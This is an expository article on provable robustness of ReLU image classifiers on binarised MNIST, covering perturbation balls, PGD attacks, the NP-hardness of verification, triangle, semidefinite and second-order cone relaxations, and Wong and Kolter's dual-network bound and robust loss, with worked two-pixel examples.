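# Provable robustness from convex relaxations of neural networks on binarised MNIST

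## Binarised MNIST, small perturbations and the ways to measure robustness

An image classifier is robust at a given image if no small change to that image alters its answer. Most neural networks are not robust, even those that label nearly every test image correctly. Adding a faint, carefully chosen pattern of noise will often make them give a wrong label, even where a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Some training methods make it possible to prove by computation, for a particular image, that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance. Such a proof is called a certificate. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, trained a network on black-and-white digits and obtained certificates for all but 3.00% of the test images. The meaning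 of that figure depends on the digits, the largest change allowed, and which of several error rates it is.

### The digits

MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Machine-learning researchers have used it since the 1990s as a first test for new methods. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total, and shows one digit from 0 to 9 in white on black. US Census Bureau employees and American high-school students wrote the digits. Pixel values usually range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with greys in between.

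The scans behind MNIST were purely black and white. Its makers introduced grey along the edges of the strokes when they shrank each digit to fit a 20-by-20 box and smoothed it. Binarised MNIST removes the grey by setting pixels below 0.5 to 0 and pixels above 0.5 to 1, and keeps the labels unchanged. People read the binarised digits about as easily as the originals, and an ordinary network loses little accuracy. Ding and colleagues trained the same small network in the standard way on each version, and it classified 98.5% of the binarised test digits correctly, compared with 99.3% of the originals.

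They used the rounded images for both training and testing. The network behind the 3.00% has no rounding step, so it must classify images with whatever greys a perturbation introduces. "Binarised" can also refer to a classifier that rounds each image it receives before classifying it. On black-and-white digits, that would make the problem trivial. If every pixel starts at 0 or 1 and none may move by more than 0.3, rounding restores the original image exactly and the perturbation has no effect.

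A binarised neural network has weights that take only two values, usually −1 and +1, which saves memory and arithmetic, but its input can be any ordinary grey image. Researchers in generative modelling also use a randomly binarised MNIST, where each pixel is white with a probability equal to its grey value.

### Scores and margins

Ding and colleagues took their training method from Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, and it applies to ReLU networks. These alternate two operations:

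$$\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0)$$

Here $z_1$ is the image, written as a list of 784 numbers. Training adjusts the matrices $W_i$ and the offsets $b_i$. The second operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces each negative number with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The last layer has no ReLU. Its ten outputs are the class scores, or logits, and the predicted digit is the one with the highest score.

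Without the ReLUs the layers would collapse into a single linear formula. With them, the network follows one linear formula in one region of the input space and a different one in the next, depending on which units are on. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a tiny example with three units:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

This equals the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. A digit classifier computes a similar kind of function with thousands of units, and nobody can read off what that function is.

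The margin against a rival class is the score for the true class minus the score for the rival. Each image has nine rival classes and therefore nine margins, and the network classifies the image correctly when all nine are positive. Proving the network robust at an image means proving that all nine margins stay positive under every permitted change to the image.

### The perturbation ball

Nobody can write down a formula for what makes a picture a 7, which is why people train networks for the job in the first place. Robustness is easier to pin down, and Bollig lists it among the properties of a classifier that one can state with full mathematical precision. The statement needs a set of permitted changes. In this work the set is the perturbation ball of radius ε around an image $x$:

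$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{\,x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every pixel } j\,\}$$

The distance between two images is the ℓ∞ norm of their difference, which is the largest change to any single pixel. All 784 pixels may change at once, each in its own direction, as long as none changes by more than ε, so the "ball" of allowed perturbations is a cube.

The result on binarised digits uses ε = 0.3. For single pixels that means:

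| Original pixel | Value | Range at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| White | 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

Every pixel in a binarised image is black or white. A black pixel can only get lighter and a white one only darker, so each has half the range of a mid-grey pixel. A small perturbation can make a mid-grey pixel clearly dark or clearly light, but it leaves a black pixel on the dark side of 0.5.

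The table assumes that all values in a perturbed image stay between 0 and 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) include this condition in their definition in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Wong and Kolter leave it out, so their definition allows a black pixel to range from −0.3 to 0.3. Their certificates remain valid under the table's assumption, because a proof that covers the larger set of perturbed images also covers the smaller one.

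A radius of 0.3 is large by the standards of the field. For CIFAR-10, a common set of small colour photographs, Ding and colleagues used 8/255, or about 0.03. A person would immediately notice a perturbation of 0.3 on a digit, as grey speckle over the background, but could nearly always still read the digit.

### Four error rates

Four different percentages describe how a network does on the same test set.

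- Clean error is the share of unperturbed test images that the network misclassifies.
- Attack error is the share that it misclassifies either as they stand or after a particular attack has searched the ball.
- Exact robust error is the share for which the network misclassifies at least one image somewhere in the ball. Tjeng and colleagues call this the adversarial error.
- Provable robust error is the share for which the proof method produces no certificate.

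Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network misclassifies 200 of the 10,000 test images. An attack finds a misclassified neighbour for another 150. A further 50 also have such a neighbour, but the attack misses it. The network is robust at another 400 images, but the proof method fails on them because its bounds are too loose. The clean error is then 2.0%, the attack error 3.5%, the exact robust error 4.0% and the provable robust error 8.0%. Someone who ran just the attack and the proof method would know only that the exact robust error lies between 3.5% and 8.0%.

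The true robust error always lies between the error found by an attack and the provable robust error. An attack counts only vulnerable images but may miss some, while a sound proof method counts all of them and possibly some robust images too. The 3.00% is a provable robust error, so at most 300 of the 10,000 rounded test digits have a misclassified image in their ball.

### What an attack can show

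The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the original image or a random point in the ball and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

$L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Its gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction that raises the loss. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls back any pixel that has left the ball. On the digits, Ding and colleagues ran 40 steps of 0.01 each. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) turned the attack into a training method called adversarial training. They pose training as a two-level problem, which is to find the worst image in each ball and choose weights that make the loss small there. PGD approximates that image,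 and the network trains on the approximation instead of the original. Their best MNIST network kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried.

If PGD finds a misclassified image in a ball, the network is not robust on that ball. Failing to find one shows very little, because a run of 40 steps checks only about 40 of the infinitely many images in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several test images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would do no better, but, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out an isolated misclassified image that gradients fail to lead to.

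Defences supported only by failed attacks have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single machine-learning conference, all claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were useless for guiding the attacker's search. Attacks designed around this problem broke six completely and one partly. For example, the output of a rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move, even when a misclassified image is close by (as it may be if the original image has grey pixels). Their attacks on adversarial training, however, did not contradict what Mądry and colleagues had claimed for it.

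Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of useless gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one. Others began to treat the absence of these signs as enough to rule out useless gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that it is not enough, because the list does not catch every case (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*).

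### Why exact answers are expensive

Computing the exact robust error means deciding, for each test image, whether any image in the ball makes some margin zero or negative. The general problem is to decide, given a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, whether any input in the region produces outputs that meet the condition. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for such problems, stated that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer can be checked quickly given the right hint, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof and repaired them.

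The hint here is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once the list is fixed, the network is a single linear formula, and linear programming, a standard technique, can quickly determine whether a suitable input exists. But if $k$ units can each be on or off, there are up to $2^k$ possible lists.

To prove hardness, Sälzer and Lange translate 3SAT into a network. 3SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for $n$ variables so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause names three variables or their negations. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A pair of ReLUs computes the input's distance from ½, which reaches ½ only if the input is exactly 0 or 1. The network adds up these distances, and one further unit per clause subtracts from the total if the clause fails. The output can therefore reach $n/2$ only if the 3SAT problem has a solution. The network needs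 just one hidden layer, and its input region, every value from 0 to 1, is the perturbation ball of radius 0.5 around a uniformly mid-grey image, so the hard cases already have the form of a robustness question.

A certificate proves the "no" answer, that the ball contains no bad image. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves the matching hardness result, that verifying this is coNP-hard for two-layer networks. So unless P = NP, no algorithm settles every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

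These are worst cases, and exact answers are sometimes possible. Tjeng and colleagues determined the exact robust error of one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. They found a misclassified neighbour for 4.38% of test images and a certificate of robustness for all the rest. They could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because many of the units never switch within the ball, so it is already known whether those units are on or off.

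Using the exact solver during training would take much longer, because it would have to run again for every image on every pass through the data. Ding and colleagues made 100 passes through 60,000 images. On a network of the same design as theirs, the solver averaged about 3.5 seconds per image at ε = 0.1, so the checks alone would take around eight months. A radius of 0.3 would be slower because more units can switch.

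Wong and Kolter avoid guessing by relaxing the problem. They replace the exact set of outputs that the network can produce on the ball with a simpler, convex set that contains it. If every margin is positive throughout the convex set, the image is certified. Otherwise, it counts towards the provable robust error, even though the network may still be robust on the ball.

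## The convex outer relaxation: bounding everything a perturbation can do

### The adversarial polytope

Wong and Kolter call the exact set of reachable outputs the adversarial polytope. It contains every list of scores that the network $f$ can produce on the ball:

$$\mathcal{Z}_\epsilon(x) = \{\, f(x') : x' \in B_\epsilon(x) \,\}$$

For a digit classifier, each member of the set is a list of ten scores, so the set lies in a ten-dimensional space regardless of how many pixels the image has. The network is robust at the image if the true class has the highest score at every point in the set.

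The perturbation ball is a cube, which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A purely linear network would map the cube to another convex set, but ReLUs fold the set and can make it non-convex. For example, take a network with one input $t$, between −1 and 1, and two outputs, $t$ and ReLU($t$). The reachable outputs form a bent line that runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (1, 1). No input produces the midpoint between the two ends, (0, 0.5), so the set of outputs is not convex. A deep network adds new folds at every layer. Its adversarial polytope therefore has flat faces but is generally not convex, even though "polytope" usually refers to a convex body.

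Convexity matters when searching for the smallest margin. The margin is a linear function of the scores, so a point in a convex set where no small step lowers the margin has the smallest margin in the whole set. In a non-convex set, a search can stop at such a point even though a lower margin exists elsewhere.

Replacing the adversarial polytope with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, would not change the minimum of a linear function. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of points in the polytope, and a linear function's value at such an average is at least its smallest value at those points. But computing the hull is as hard as the original problem, so Wong and Kolter build their larger convex set one ReLU at a time.

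### The triangle relaxation

A ReLU takes an input $\hat z$ and returns an output $z$. Suppose we know bounds $l \le \hat z \le u$ that hold over the whole ball. If $l \ge 0$, the unit is always on and $z = \hat z$. If $u \le 0$, it is always off and $z = 0$. Such units are called stable, and they need no approximation because both formulas are already linear.

An unstable unit has $l < 0 < u$. Its graph is a bent line from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The relaxation replaces that line with all the points that satisfy three inequalities:

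$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l}$$

The first two constraints keep $z$ on or above the bent line. The third keeps it on or below the straight line joining the two ends, which has slope $u/(u - l)$. The permitted points fill a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, so this is called the triangle relaxation, for instance in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). The triangle has base $|l|$ and height $u$, so its area is $|l|u/2$. The area shrinks to zero as either bound reaches zero, where the unit becomes stable.

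*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that the triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over its input range. No convex relaxation of a single ReLU over the same range can be smaller, which limits how tight any method that relaxes each unit separately can be.

The error is also one-sided, since the relaxed unit's output is never below the real unit's. The excess is largest at $\hat z = 0$, where the real unit outputs 0 and the triangle allows anything up to $u|l|/(u + |l|)$. In a network with one hidden layer, the excess weakens the bound only when the unit's output counts against the true class, because a larger output then lowers the margin.

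The relaxation needs $l$ and $u$ for every unit. For a unit in the first hidden layer with weights $w$, moving each pixel by at most ε moves $\hat z$ by at most $r = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If $\hat z$ equals $v$ at the original image, then $l = v - r$ and $u = v + r$, and both are exact. Deeper units take their inputs from units that are already relaxed, so their bounds must hold for every value the earlier triangles allow. Wong and Kolter work forward layer by layer, bounding each unit's input with the same dual bound they later apply to the margin. Any valid $l$ and $u$ give a valid triangle, but looser bounds make the triangle larger.

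### The linear program

The relaxed problem for one image and one rival class is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & (\hat z_k)_{\text{true}} - (\hat z_k)_{\text{rival}} \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_j - \epsilon \le (z_1)_j \le x_j + \epsilon && \text{for every pixel } j \\
& \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i && \text{for every layer} \\
& z = \hat z && \text{for units that are always on} \\
& z = 0 && \text{for units that are always off} \\
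& \text{the three triangle inequalities} && \text{for unstable units}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\hat z_k$ is the list of final scores. The pixels and the values at every unit are all variables, subject only to these constraints. The constraints and the quantity to minimise are all linear, so this is a linear program. The set of score lists that the constraints allow is the convex outer relaxation, written $\tilde{\mathcal{Z}}_\epsilon(x)$.

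Wong and Kolter note that PLANET, an exact solver from 2017, had already used the triangles as one step in a larger search over on/off patterns. They drop the search and use only the relaxation.

Each image needs nine such programs, one for each other digit class. The convolutional network that Wong and Kolter trained on MNIST has 4,804 ReLUs, and 100 passes through the training images would mean solving 54 million programs of that size. During training they therefore compute only the dual bound, a guaranteed lower bound on each program's minimum that takes much less computation.

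### Why a positive minimum is a proof

The proof has to show that the relaxation includes every output the real network can produce from an image in the ball. For any such image $x'$, the values at all the network's units satisfy every constraint of the linear program, as one can check layer by layer.

1. The pixels satisfy the first constraint because $x'$ is in the ball.
2. Suppose the recorded values satisfy all the constraints up to some layer. The next inputs $\hat z$ satisfy the linear equation because the network computes them with it. They also lie between their bounds $l$ and $u$, since those bounds hold for everything that the earlier constraints permit.
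3. A stable unit satisfies its equation exactly. An unstable one outputs $\max(\hat z, 0)$, which is at least 0 and at least $\hat z$. If $\hat z \le 0$, the output is 0, and the upper line is not below 0 because $\hat z \ge l$. If $\hat z > 0$, the output is $\hat z$, and the inequality $\hat z \le u(\hat z - l)/(u - l)$ rearranges to $\hat z \le u$, which is true.

Repeating the last two steps up to the final layer shows that $\mathcal{Z}_\epsilon(x)$ lies inside $\tilde{\mathcal{Z}}_\epsilon(x)$. A minimum over a larger set can't be higher than a minimum over a smaller set inside it, so

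$$\min_{\tilde{\mathcal{Z}}_\epsilon(x)} \text{margin} \;\le\; \min_{\mathcal{Z}_\epsilon(x)} \text{margin}$$

If the left side is positive, so is the right. When the left side is positive for all nine rivals, the image has a certificate. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves soundness by the same induction and stresses that a relaxation may add activations that no real input could cause, but must never exclude one that a real input could cause.

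If the left side is negative, the test is inconclusive, because the right side could still have either sign. The solver also returns the pixel values at which it found the minimum, and one can run the real network on that image. If the network misclassifies it, the image is an adversarial example; otherwise, the test remains inconclusive.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, one white and one black, so $x = (1, 0)$. With ε = 0.3, the pixel $x_1$ ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 and $x_2$ from −0.3 to 0.3. The network has two hidden units, with inputs

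$$a = x_1 - x_2, \qquad b = x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

and its margin is ReLU($a$) − ReLU($b$). At the original image $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the margin is 1. Over the ball, $a$ runs from 0.4 to 1.6, so that unit is always on, while $b$ runs from −0.6 to 0.6, so that unit is unstable.

The true minimum of the margin is 0.4. The unit for $a$ is always on, so the margin is $a$ − ReLU($b$). Where $b \ge 0$, this is $(x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) = 1 - 2x_2$, which is at least 0.4. Where $b \le 0$, it is $x_1 - x_2$, which is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The image (0.7, 0.3) has a margin of exactly 0.4.

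**The triangle relaxation.** With $l = -0.6$ and $u = 0.6$, the upper line is $z_b \le 0.5b + 0.3$, where $z_b$ is the relaxed output of the unstable unit. A larger $z_b$ lowers the margin, so the minimum lies on that line. Substituting gives

$$a - 0.5b - 0.3 \;=\; 0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2 + 0.2$$

This is smallest at $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, where it equals 0.35 − 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.1. At that image $b = 0$, so the real unit outputs 0, but the triangle allows 0.3. That excess is the whole difference between 0.1 and the true 0.4.

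A cruder method bounds each unit separately, keeping only its lowest and highest output. ReLU($a$) is at least 0.4 and ReLU($b$) is at most 0.6, which gives a bound of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. This bound combines two extremes that never occur in the same image, since $a$ equals 0.4 only at (0.7, 0.3), where $b$ is 0, and $b$ equals 0.6 only at (1.3, 0.3), where $a$ is 1. The linear program avoids this particular mistake because $a$ and $b$ remain functions of the same two pixels.

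Now subtract 0.2 from the margin, which amounts to changing one offset in the last layer:

| Method | Lowest margin | After subtracting 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Separate intervals | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The network is still robust at this image, with a margin of at least 0.2 everywhere in the ball, but the triangle relaxation no longer certifies it. The real network correctly classifies the solver's candidate image, (0.7, 0.3).

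In this example, the pairs of hidden outputs that the real network can reach fill a region with corners (0.4, 0), (1.6, 0) and (1, 0.6). This region is already convex, so the fold isn't why the relaxation is larger. The relaxation adds two corners, at (0.4, 0.3) and (1.6, 0.3), because the triangle for $b$ depends only on the range of $b$, and not on which values of $a$ can occur with an output of 0.3.

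The image would be certified if the pixels had to stay between 0 and 1. In that case $b$ would run only from −0.3 to 0.3, the excess at $b = 0$ would fall to 0.15, and the triangle bound after the subtraction would be 0.05. Wong and Kolter's method leaves out this limit, so it does not certify the image.

### Why the bound loosens as ε grows

Leaving ε as a variable in the example, with the original margin, gives these lower bounds for any ε up to 0.5:

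$$\text{exact: } 1 - 2\epsilon, \qquad \text{triangle: } 1 - 3\epsilon, \qquad \text{intervals: } 1 - 4\epsilon$$

The network is robust at every radius below 1/2. The triangle relaxation can prove this only for radii below 1/3, and separate intervals can prove it only for radii below 1/4.

A larger radius loosens the relaxation in two ways. For a first-layer unit with value $v$ at the original image and reach $r = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, the triangle has area

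$$\frac{|l|\,u}{2} = \frac{(r - v)(r + v)}{2} = \frac{r^2 - v^2}{2}$$

once $r$ exceeds $|v|$, and zero before that. So as ε grows, more units cross the threshold and become unstable, and the triangles of those already past it keep growing, roughly with the square of ε once $r$ is well above $|v|$. In deeper layers the slack compounds. An oversized triangle in one layer widens the ranges $[l, u]$ in the next, which enlarges the triangles there.

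Wong and Kolter plotted the true adversarial polytope next to its relaxation for random networks with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs. With only two inputs, they could plot the true set by sampling the ball densely. The relaxation followed the true set very closely at ε = 0.05, was looser at 0.1, and was much larger than the true set at 0.25. They attribute the trend to the number of unstable units and the growing freedom that each triangle allows.

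For one of the networks at ε = 0.05, the first output actually varied between 1.81 and 1.85, and the relaxation gave nearly the same range. Bounds computed from separate intervals ran from −11.68 to 13.47, more than 600 times as wide. The interval bounds loosen a little at every layer because the method ignores how the units vary together, and after four hidden layers of 100 units they carry hardly any information.

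These networks were untrained, and Wong and Kolter warn against drawing strong conclusions from them. A network trained against the relaxation can have far fewer unstable units, but the problem persists for networks in general. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that even modern verifiers, which add case-by-case search and extra constraints to linear relaxations, typically become less effective at larger radii. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues give the same two causes.

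### Semidefinite relaxations

While Wong and Kolter were developing their method, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, developed a different relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. The margin can change within the ball by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) of its gradient there. In these networks, the gradient depends on the image only through which hidden units are on, so they let each unit be on, off or anything in between, independently of the others.

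That leaves a maximisation over products of pairs of variables, which is similar to the NP-hard problem MAXCUT. The relaxation replaces the products with the entries of a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. The result is a semidefinite program, which is convex but slower to solve than a linear program.

In the two-pixel example, the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 2, and the semidefinite program bounds it above by $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.3 × 2.41, or about 0.28. After the subtraction this leaves 0.08, which is enough to certify the example, as the triangle relaxation failed to do. The program depends only on the weights, so one solution per pair of classes works for every image.

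On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues used a semidefinite method to train a network with 4.2% clean error and a provable robust error of 35%. Wong and Kolter's linear method reached a provable robust error of 5.82% at the same radius, with a convolutional network that the semidefinite method could not handle. On the smaller networks that Raghunathan and colleagues had used, the linear method gave a lower provable robust error but a higher clean error, so its advantage came partly from its ability to use deeper networks.

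*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, later extended the idea to any number of layers. It describes a ReLU exactly by three conditions, $z \ge 0$, $z \ge \hat z$ and $z(z - \hat z) = 0$, and relaxes only the products. The triangle relaxation is tighter for a single ReLU, but the semidefinite program is usually tighter for several, because its matrix also has entries for products of different units and so restricts which outputs can occur together.

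They compared the methods on three MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The first column of figures gives the attack error, and the others give the provable robust error under each method:

| How the network was trained | PGD attack | Linear program | One-layer semidefinite | Multi-layer semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the one-layer semidefinite bound | 15% | 97% | 35% | 20% |
| Against the linear relaxation | 18% | 22% | 93% | 20% |
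| Adversarial training with PGD | 9% | 100% | not given | 18% |

The linear program left only 22% of images uncertified on the network trained against it, but almost all of them on the other two. The one-layer semidefinite bound did much better on its own network than on the one trained against the linear relaxation. So a poor result from either method on a network trained some other way is weak evidence that the network is vulnerable. The multi-layer program was much less sensitive to the training method.

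### Second-order cone relaxations

The multi-layer semidefinite program takes a lot of computation because its matrix has a row and a column for every pixel and every unit. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit for such methods at about 10,000 units. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) keep only a small part of this matrix. They start from the triangle relaxation and choose a few pairs of variables that seem likely to matter, at most 32 per hidden layer in their main experiments. For each pair, they add a new variable that stands for the product. Linear inequalities restrict it to values the product could take given the ranges of the two original variables. Another condition requires its square to be at most the product of two more variables, which stand for the squares of the original two.

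That last condition is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a condition on one huge matrix. The new relaxation keeps all the triangle constraints, so its bound is never looser than the linear bound computed from the same ranges.

On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, trained with a semidefinite bound, Maleki and colleagues certified these shares of test images at ε = 0.1:

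| Relaxation | Images certified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.31% | not given |
| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 0.31 minutes |
| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 329 minutes |

PGD failed on 90.00% of the images, so the semidefinite program came close to the best possible result, but it took more than five hours per image. Maleki and colleagues cut that to 45 minutes by trying faster relaxations first and using the semidefinite program only for the rival classes that remained unresolved. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tightens the relaxation further by requiring the matrix entries to be non-negative. Across 100 test networks, its bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

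Such gains are large for networks trained without the triangle relaxation in mind. Maleki and colleagues also tested an MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, using the original grey digits and the same radius as the binarised result, ε = 0.3. The second-order cone relaxation certified 51.00% of 300 test images, and PGD failed on 51.33%. A tighter relaxation could therefore have certified at most one more image, and any further improvement would have required training a different network.

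## Training a network against the bound

Solving the linear program exactly is feasible for testing a finished network, but not for training one. Each image requires nine programs, plus two for every hidden unit to find the tightest ranges $[l, u]$. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) solved these programs for a selection of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. Training would take far more computation, because the weights change after every batch of images and the programs would have to be solved again each time.

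### Lower bounds from duality

Wong and Kolter use duality to avoid the solver. Every linear program that minimises something has a dual, a second linear program that maximises a lower bound on that minimum. A lower bound comes from multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers, called multipliers, and adding them so that the variables cancel.

In the two-pixel example, using the upper line of the triangle once gave

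$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; 0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2 + 0.2$$

Adding 0.5 times the constraint $x_1 \ge 0.7$ and 1.5 times the constraint $x_2 \le 0.3$ cancels the pixel variables and leaves a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin. Anyone can check this bound by arithmetic, without knowing how the multipliers 1, 0.5 and 1.5 were found.

A set of multipliers that makes the variables cancel properly is a feasible dual solution, and every feasible dual solution gives a valid lower bound. The best one gives a bound equal to the linear program's minimum. A solver searches for the best multipliers, while Wong and Kolter use a formula that produces reasonably good ones directly. Poor multipliers may make the bound too loose to certify an image, but the bound is still valid, so they never produce a false certificate.

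### The dual network

The formula has the form of a neural network that runs backwards, from the scores to the pixels. Let $c$ be a list with +1 for the true class, −1 for the rival and 0 for the other classes, so that the margin is $c^T \hat z_k$. The backward pass is then

$$\nu_k = -c, \qquad \hat\nu_i = W_i^T \nu_{i+1}, \qquad \nu_i = D_i \hat\nu_i$$

The entries of $\hat\nu_i$ belong to the outputs of the units in layer $i$, and those of $\nu_i$ belong to their inputs. Each entry is the rate at which the bound on the margin falls as that value rises. $D_i$ multiplies each unit's entry by a slope:

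| Unit | Slope in $D_i$ |
|---|---|
| Always off | 0 |
| Always on | 1 |
| Unstable | $u/(u - l)$ |

The dual network uses the same matrices as ordinary backpropagation, which has a slope of 0 or 1 at every unit. The two differ only at unstable units, which are on for some inputs in the ball and off for others.

The triangle's upper line has slope $u/(u-l)$. If raising an unstable unit's output would lower the margin, the worst case is the highest output that the triangle allows, so the bound uses the upper line. If raising the output would raise the margin, the worst case is the lowest output, which lies on the triangle's bent lower edge. Any straight line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below that edge, and so gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter use $u/(u-l)$ again, which makes the whole backward pass linear, though they could search for the best slope in each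 such case.

This choice can lose precision. A unit whose input ranges from −0.6 to 0.6 never outputs less than 0, but a line of slope 0.5 through the origin goes down to −0.3. Salman and colleagues show that several other verification methods use the same kind of backward pass with different slopes. One of them, CROWN, sets the lower slope separately for each unit.

The bound itself is

$$J \;=\; -\hat\nu_1^T x \;-\; \sum_{\text{layers } i} b_i^T \nu_{i+1} \;-\; \epsilon\lVert\hat\nu_1\rVert_1 \;+\; \sum_{\text{unstable units}} l\,[\nu]_+$$

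where $[\nu]_+$ means $\nu$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the last sum, $l$ and $\nu$ are each unstable unit's own lower bound and entry.

For the two-pixel example, the margin is ReLU($a$) − ReLU($b$), so the pass reaches the hidden units with $\hat\nu_2 = (-1, 1)$. The unit for $a$ is always on and keeps its −1. The unit for $b$ is unstable with $l = -0.6$ and $u = 0.6$, so its slope is 0.5 and its entry becomes 0.5. Since $a = x_1 - x_2$ and $b = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, the entries for the pixels are

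$$\hat\nu_1 = (-1 + 0.5,\; 1 + 0.5) = (-0.5,\; 1.5)$$

The four terms of $J$ are then:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $-\hat\nu_1^T x$ | Contribution of the original image, (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| $-\sum b_i^T \nu_{i+1}$ | Contribution of the offsets (here only the −1 in $b$) | 0.5 |
| $-\epsilon\lVert\hat\nu_1\rVert_1$ | The most that a perturbation can take away, 0.3 × (0.5 + 1.5) | −0.6 |
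| $\sum l\,[\nu]_+$ | Allowance for the triangle, −0.6 × 0.5 | −0.3 |

The terms add up to 0.1, the same as the linear program's minimum. The only unstable unit counts against the true class, so the fixed slope does not loosen the bound here.

The last term comes from the relaxation. Each unstable unit whose activation lowers the true class's margin contributes the largest gap between the triangle and the ReLU, $u|l|/(u+|l|)$, multiplied by the unit's weight in the margin. If every unit is stable, the term is zero, the network is linear on the ball, and $J$ is the exact lowest margin.

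### Ranges for the hidden units

The backward pass needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit, and the same bound, $J$, provides them. $J$ is a lower bound on any linear function of a layer's values, so one can treat a hidden unit's input as the network's output. Starting the pass with $c = 1$ for that unit gives $l$. Starting with $c = -1$ gives a lower bound on the negated input, and reversing its sign gives $u$.

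The algorithm calculates the ranges layer by layer, from the first hidden layer to the scores. The first layer's ranges follow directly from the weights and ε. They determine which of its units are unstable and what their slopes are, which is enough for the pass to bound the second layer. The first two layers then give the ranges in the third, and so on. Because the pass is linear, the algorithm can keep the matrices from earlier layers and multiply them by the next layer's weights instead of starting again each time.

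Suppose the margin in the two-pixel example were the input to a unit in a second hidden layer. The dual bound gives it a range from 0.1 to 1.6, so the unit is always on and needs no triangle. Separate intervals would give −0.2 to 1.6, so the unit would count as unstable, and its triangle would loosen every later bound even though the real unit never switches off.

### The robust loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. If $m_r$ is the margin against rival $r$, the loss for one image is

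$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_r e^{-m_r}\Big)$$

It depends on the scores only through the nine margins, and it falls whenever one of them grows. The robust loss is the same formula with each margin replaced by its lower bound $J_r$:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_r e^{-J_r}\Big)$$

For every image in the ball, including those that only a future attack would find, all nine margins are at least their bounds, so the ordinary loss is at most $L_{\text{robust}}$. Even when the individual bounds are exact, $L_{\text{robust}}$ is usually larger than the highest ordinary loss in the ball, because it combines the lowest margins against each rival, which may occur at different images.

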